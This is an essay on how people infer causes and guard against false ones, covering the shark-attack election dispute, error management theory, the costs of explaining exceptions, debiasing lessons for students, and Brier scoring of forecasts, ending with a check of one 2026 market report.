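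In 1983 James Bettman and Barton Weitz compared how companies explained their results in annual report letters to shareholders from 1972, a good year for American business, and 1974, a recession year. Companies blamed poor results on outside causes more than they credited such causes for good results. This looks like self-serving attribution, and managers have an obvious reason to reassure shareholders, but many of the excuses may have been true given the recession. To show that a company was biased, a researcher would need a separate estimate of how much the economy had helped or hurt it.

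### When the best record is not the best sign

In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the very best performers can be less skilled on average than the next best. A company looking for a new leader can therefore be wrong to choose the person with the best record.

Regression to the mean alone does not produce this reversal. If luck affects everyone's results equally, the top performers should still do better next time than the runners-up. The order can reverse when luck affects some people's results more than others' and an extreme result suggests that the person is in the more affected group.

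Suppose 1,000 managers each launch ten products. Half are skilled, with an 80% chance of success, and half are average, with a 50% chance. Half of each group work in ordinary markets, where every launch is independent. The others work in runaway markets, where one success guarantees the next and one failure dooms the rest. In a runaway market, the first launch decides everything, so every manager ends up with ten successes or none. The best records would then look like this:

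| Successes out of ten | Skilled managers | Average managers | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 227 | 125 | 64% |
| 9 | 67 | 2 | 96% |
| 8 | 75 | 11 | 87% |
| 7 | 50 | 29 | 63% |

A manager with nine successes out of ten is much more likely to be skilled than one with a perfect record. A perfect record is about as informative as seven successes, because most managers with perfect records needed to be lucky only once. In the ordinary markets alone, about 99% of managers with perfect records would be skilled. An employer therefore needs to know how earlier success affects later success before judging a record.

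Repeated selection can cause a similar problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that when poor performers keep dropping out, the average skill of those who remain can rise at first and later fall. This can happen even if skilled people take as many risks as others.

### Shark attacks and a president

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that in November voters there punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks. They compared the change in Wilson's vote share since the previous election in beach counties with the change in other counties. They estimated that he lost more than 3 percentage points in the affected counties (Salon, 2022) and about ten points in beach communities, according to a passage quoted in Southern Fried Science's *How the summer of sharks reshaped our understanding of US presidential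 elections*. They thought voters were reacting blindly, since no government could have stopped the sharks.

*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2016; journal version 2018) challenged both the general idea and the evidence from New Jersey. Fowler and Hall collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and on county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect. The New Jersey result became smaller and weaker when they analysed it in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels had also found an effect among towns in one beach county, but it shrank when Fowler and Hall corrected errors about town boundaries, and it did not appear in the other beach counties.

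Their most damaging check was a placebo test, which applies the same method to elections without any shark attacks. If the method often finds an "effect" in those elections, finding one in 1916 is weak evidence that the attacks changed votes. False effects can appear because beach counties have similar economies, and their votes can shift together for many reasons. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports that Achen and Bartels had found a p-value of about 0.01, but the placebo tests suggested about 0.32, far too high to rule out chance.

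Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks influence elections in general, so the other attacks were irrelevant to their argument. The 1916 attacks were unusual because they hurt the tourist trade of a whole coast. This is a fair answer to the national data but not to the placebo tests, which concern the New Jersey result itself. Southern Fried Science describes an eventual near-consensus that the 1916 attacks probably cost Wilson some votes in New Jersey, but that shark attacks do not generally affect elections. The placebo tests make even the New Jersey effect doubtful. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) continues the discussion of tourism's role.

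Even a real loss of votes would not prove that voters were irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside politicians' control change what voters can learn about them. Suppose 60% of mayors are competent, compared with 50% of their challengers. In a quiet year, voters can't tell which mayors are competent, so they sensibly re-elect them all. A flood exposes the incompetent 40%, and voters replace them. Floods would then cut the re-election rate from 100% to 60%, even though no voter blamed a mayor for the flood.

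Voters have less to learn from a shark attack, because a president can do little about it. They might still learn from how the government treats seaside towns that have lost their summer income. To rule this out, a researcher would need an event that hurt voters but gave the government nothing to respond to.

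## When is it worth looking for a cause, and what prevents false ones?

A rustle in the grass is probably the wind, but stepping back takes only a few seconds and may prevent a snake bite. Suspecting causes can therefore be useful even if most of the suspicions are wrong. Whether it is useful depends on how likely a suspicion is to be right, and on how much harm a false suspicion does compared with a missed cause.

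### When false alarms are cheap

Suppose a false alarm costs c, a missed cause costs m, and p is the probability that the suspected cause is real. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × c and doing nothing costs p × m, so it pays to act when:

p > c ÷ (c + m)

If c is 1 and m is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If 100 alarms each have a 6% chance of being real, responding to all of them wastes 94 units on average, while ignoring them all loses 6 × 19, or 114. Responding is therefore the better policy, even though most of the alarms are false.

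In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply this reasoning to evolution. According to their error management theory, if one mistake was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured people who tended to make the less harmful one. In their example, there are nine sticks for every snake, moving away does 1 unit of harm, and letting a snake come close can do 50. A person should then move away even if a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what they see. Because sticks are also more common, the probability of a snake may be only about 2%.

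The same rule can make people harder to convince. Haselton and Nettle also consider a woman judging whether a man will stay to help raise a child. If being deserted does her 30 units of harm and turning down a committed partner does 5, she should accept him only if she is at least 30/35, or 86%, sure he will stay.

There is some evidence of such biases in perception. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, people judged sounds that were growing louder to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance. This bias would give a listener extra time to get out of the way of an approaching object. But it is easy to think of an evolutionary advantage after finding a bias, so the theory is more convincing when it predicts a bias that nobody has yet looked for.

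In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko derived a similar condition for superstition to evolve. They showed that natural selection can favour frequent mistakes about causes if the occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. Selection can even favour responding to something that never signals danger, if an animal can't easily distinguish it from something that sometimes does.

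The formula applies only if acting on a real cause prevents the harm. Stepping away from a snake prevents a bite, but a lucky charm that prevents nothing is not worth using, however great the danger.

### Acting on a cause without believing in it

Being willing to act on weak evidence does not justify feeling sure. Haselton and Nettle use "belief" to mean behaving as if something were true, which a person can do while thinking it is probably false.

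*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Most people who accept it will lose, but accepting is sensible and requires no false belief about the odds.

They also ran an experiment with 670 people at the University of Zurich. Participants guessed whether a hidden colour was red or blue. The probability of red was 1/3. Each participant received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, both mistakes cost 6 Swiss francs. In others, guessing blue when the answer was red cost 12 francs.

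By Bayes' rule, the probability of red after a hint of red is 43%. If both mistakes carry the same penalty, red is the better guess only when its probability is above 50%, so the best guess is still blue. If missing red carries twice the penalty of missing blue, that threshold falls to 33% and the best guess becomes red, although blue remains more likely. Participants guessed red much more often when the penalty for missing it was larger.

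Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a supposed bias towards seeing hidden agents. They told some participants that "we" would reward or punish them if the colour was red, instead of saying that their income would rise or fall. This had no detectable effect on their guesses. The wording may have been too mild, but the experiment shows that unequal costs can change what people do without this bias.

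Unequal costs don't justify most false explanations of share prices. An investor who sells on a false suspicion may miss a gain about as large as the loss they would have avoided if the suspicion had been correct. Selling therefore makes sense only if the suspicion is more than about 50% likely to be right, and trading fees raise that threshold. Someone who would be ruined by a crash has reason to be more cautious, but they can hold fewer shares without believing any particular story about why prices will fall.

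### What people learn by explaining

Looking for explanations can also help people learn. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, propose that explaining leads people to look for patterns that unify what they are learning. In their experiments, people who explained were more likely to discover a pattern that covered many cases, even when a narrower one was easier to notice. In a 1991 study by Douglas Needham and Ian Begg, people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems solved similar problems better than people who memorised the solutions, but remembered the original examples less well.

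In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested what happens when the pattern has exceptions. They asked 240 people to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each description included a unique colour and a clue about climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles". For half the participants, the climate clue always matched the name. For the other half, it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles, and which two could change from round to round, so the only reliable method was to memorise the colours.

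After each answer, some participants explained why the vehicle might be a Dax or a Kez, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Everyone continued until they got all ten right or completed 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, those who explained learned slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

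In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten imaginary individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted who gave, either perfectly or with two exceptions, but names and photographs always identified the donors. One group explained each individual's behaviour while learning, and the other expected to explain it later. When there were exceptions, the group that explained while learning made more mistakes, by 0.54 standard deviations, and was still making more mistakes about the exceptions in the fifth and last round.

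In *Why We Wonder Why*, an interview with Steve Ayan, Lombrozo describes this experiment as a case of people looking for a perfect pattern that isn't there. Williams and colleagues suggest that explaining chance events could strengthen superstitions in the same way, but they did not test this. Their participants could succeed by memorising individuals because the same ones kept returning. No day on the stock market repeats, so an investor has to rely on general patterns and may be right to ignore a few exceptions. It would be a mistake to invent a new reason for each exception so that the pattern still seems perfect.

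### Explaining the opposite result

A simple way to guard against false causes is to ask how one would have explained a different outcome. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second plausible outcome makes people less convinced of the first.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests two reasons why this might work. People may compromise between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. Either would help someone who was too confident, but it would also weaken a well-supported belief, as when the detective-story readers went back to 50% after a useless clue.

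Considering the opposite has had mixed results when people judge suppliers. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, some participants first saw a high figure, which tends to pull later ratings upwards. Those who then considered the opposite put their chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who did not, but their ratings of its service did not differ. The study tested for a change in only one direction, and the differences that passed would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. It also examined the influence of a starting figure rather than of explanations.

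An early diagnosis can make doctors overlook others. This remedy might help, but *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found only limited evidence that it improves clinical reasoning. In one study it describes, medical students who used a new format for presenting cases considered a wider range of diagnoses. That is encouraging, but considering more diagnoses is useful only if it leads to more correct ones.

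People can also try to judge an event as if they did not know how it ended. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who had first judged with hindsight gave lower estimates of an outcome's probability after receiving this instruction. In Fischhoff's experiments, however, people who received a similar instruction still overestimated the known outcome's probability on average.

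### Teaching people to compare

The best-tested remedy for false causes is teaching people to compare what happens with and without a supposed cause, which is what ΔP measures. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues tried this with 62 teenagers at a technology summer camp (*Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, 2013). Martínez, Matute and colleagues tested a similar lesson with 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools (*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, 2024).

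The lesson began with a trick in which instructors gave students a metal ring that supposedly improved mental and physical abilities. Students solved puzzles while wearing it, and volunteers tried physical exercises without the ring and then with it, by which time they had warmed up. About 90% of the students thought the ring worked at least a little.

The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained that testing it would require a fair comparison. For example, if fertilised plants in rainy Bilbao grow better than unfertilised ones in the Sahara, that doesn't show that the fertiliser works.

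Afterwards, students tested an imaginary drug on 40 patients, deciding who should receive it. Patients recovered 75% of the time with or without the drug. Students who had taken the lesson rated the drug 0.48 standard deviations less effective, on average, than did students who had attended a talk on astronomy. With a difference that large, roughly 68% of the trained students would rate the drug lower than the average untrained student. The trained students also gave the drug to fewer patients (53% versus 66%), so they saw more cases of what happened without it.

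The lesson did not make students doubt everything. When a second drug raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%, the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably.

Six months later, Martínez and colleagues gave 353 students a similar task about injections that might make aliens harmless. Those who had taken the lesson still did better, by 0.27 standard deviations. But only they had done the earlier drug task, so practice may account for some of the difference. In the main study, the researchers assigned whole classes to the lesson because pupils could not mix during the pandemic, but analysed the students as if they were independent. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so the result is less precise than it appears.

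*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* points out another limitation of the 2013 trial: the test resembled the lesson. The alien scenario partly addresses this, but someone who can test whether an imaginary injection works may still accept a poor explanation of why their team lost.

Giving people information about a comparison does not always prevent false beliefs about causes. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) told some people that patients had been chosen at random to receive a treatment. Random assignment rules out many other explanations for a difference between the groups, but telling people about it did not reduce their false beliefs in the treatment.

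The way researchers present results can affect whether people see a false cause. In *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, people who saw patients as icons in a table, or in a tree diagram showing how many recovered, were less likely to believe a useless drug worked than people who saw one patient at a time. A table of numbers did not help. People who said they had compared recovery rates gave more accurate ratings, which suggests that a good display works by making the comparison easier.

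This remedy requires cases without the supposed cause. A teenager can withhold an imaginary drug, but investors can't rerun a Friday on the stock market to see how prices would have moved without a central banker's speech. They can only compare similar days, which will differ in other ways too. That may be one reason it is hard to protect people from market stories. Barron and Fries made three attempts to do so, and all of them failed.

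### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

Another remedy is to write down a forecast before the outcome is known. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome by an average of 7.2 points. Yet they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. People can therefore misremember a forecast even when they don't feel that they knew the outcome all along.

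A written forecast prevents this error because the person can look up what they predicted. But the study did not test whether people who keep written forecasts accept fewer false causes. Someone can still read an old forecast, see that it was wrong and invent a reason why it should have been right.

Scoring makes that harder. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average of this quantity over many forecasts:

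(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a commentator predicts each day whether the market will rise or fall and is right 60% of the time, which would be impressive. If the commentator claims to be 90% sure every time, the score is:

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

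This is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day. If the same commentator claimed to be only 60% sure, the score would be slightly better, at 0.24. Overconfidence therefore worsens the score even of someone with real skill.

It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. A researcher would need about 200 independent forecasts, or one every trading day for most of a year, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a commentator who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. Few explanations of a single event lead to that many predictions.

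Scores can also improve without a better understanding of causes. One of Koijen and Levy's methods improved them mostly by making language models less optimistic. Someone who learns to say 60% instead of 90% after a poor score is more honest about their uncertainty, but may know no more about why prices move.

### Checking one market report

Xinhua said the S&P 500 fell on Friday 28 August 2026 because Kevin Warsh's speech had hinted at higher interest rates. Four questions help to judge this explanation.

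If shares had risen, a reporter could easily have given the expectation of higher rates as the cause, writing that investors were relieved to see the Federal Reserve taking inflation seriously. The Associated Press had already mentioned the same expectation when the index was flat, and on 2 December the Dow rose despite an expected rate increase. The likelihood ratio for the fall in shares is therefore probably not far above 1.

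If investors heard a hint of higher interest rates in the speech, short-term bond yields should have risen, and they did. A fall would have made this explanation much harder to defend. So there is better evidence that the speech changed investors' expectations than that this change lowered share prices.

*Did anyone state it beforehand?* Xinhua's report appeared after the market had closed, so it was not a forecast. An investor could have written on Thursday, "If Warsh hints at higher rates, short-term yields will rise and the S&P 500 will close lower". That prediction would have deserved some credit, though one correct guess about the market's direction is not impressive.

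*How often is the proposed cause present on ordinary days?* Worries about interest rates are common, even though Warsh does not give a major speech every day. 24/7 Wall St. used them to explain three falls that August. The 0.25% fall was less than half the average daily move that Cutler and colleagues measured, so a fall that size would need no special cause even if Warsh had said nothing.

*What does it predict next?* The explanation suggests that if short-term yields jump in the half-hour after a Federal Reserve decision, the S&P 500 will usually fall in the same half-hour. An investor could write that down with a probability of, say, 70%, and score it each time yields jump. If the index fell only half the time, the average score would be 0.29, which is worse than the score for saying 50% each time. The explanation gives no reason to expect shares to fall on Monday, because Friday's closing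 price should already reflect the speech.

The Federal Reserve makes only eight or nine such decisions in a typical year, and yields jump after only some of them, so the test would take years. If the prediction came true, it would support a general link between interest rates and share prices, but the investor still would not know whether Warsh's speech made the index lose a quarter of a per cent that Friday.
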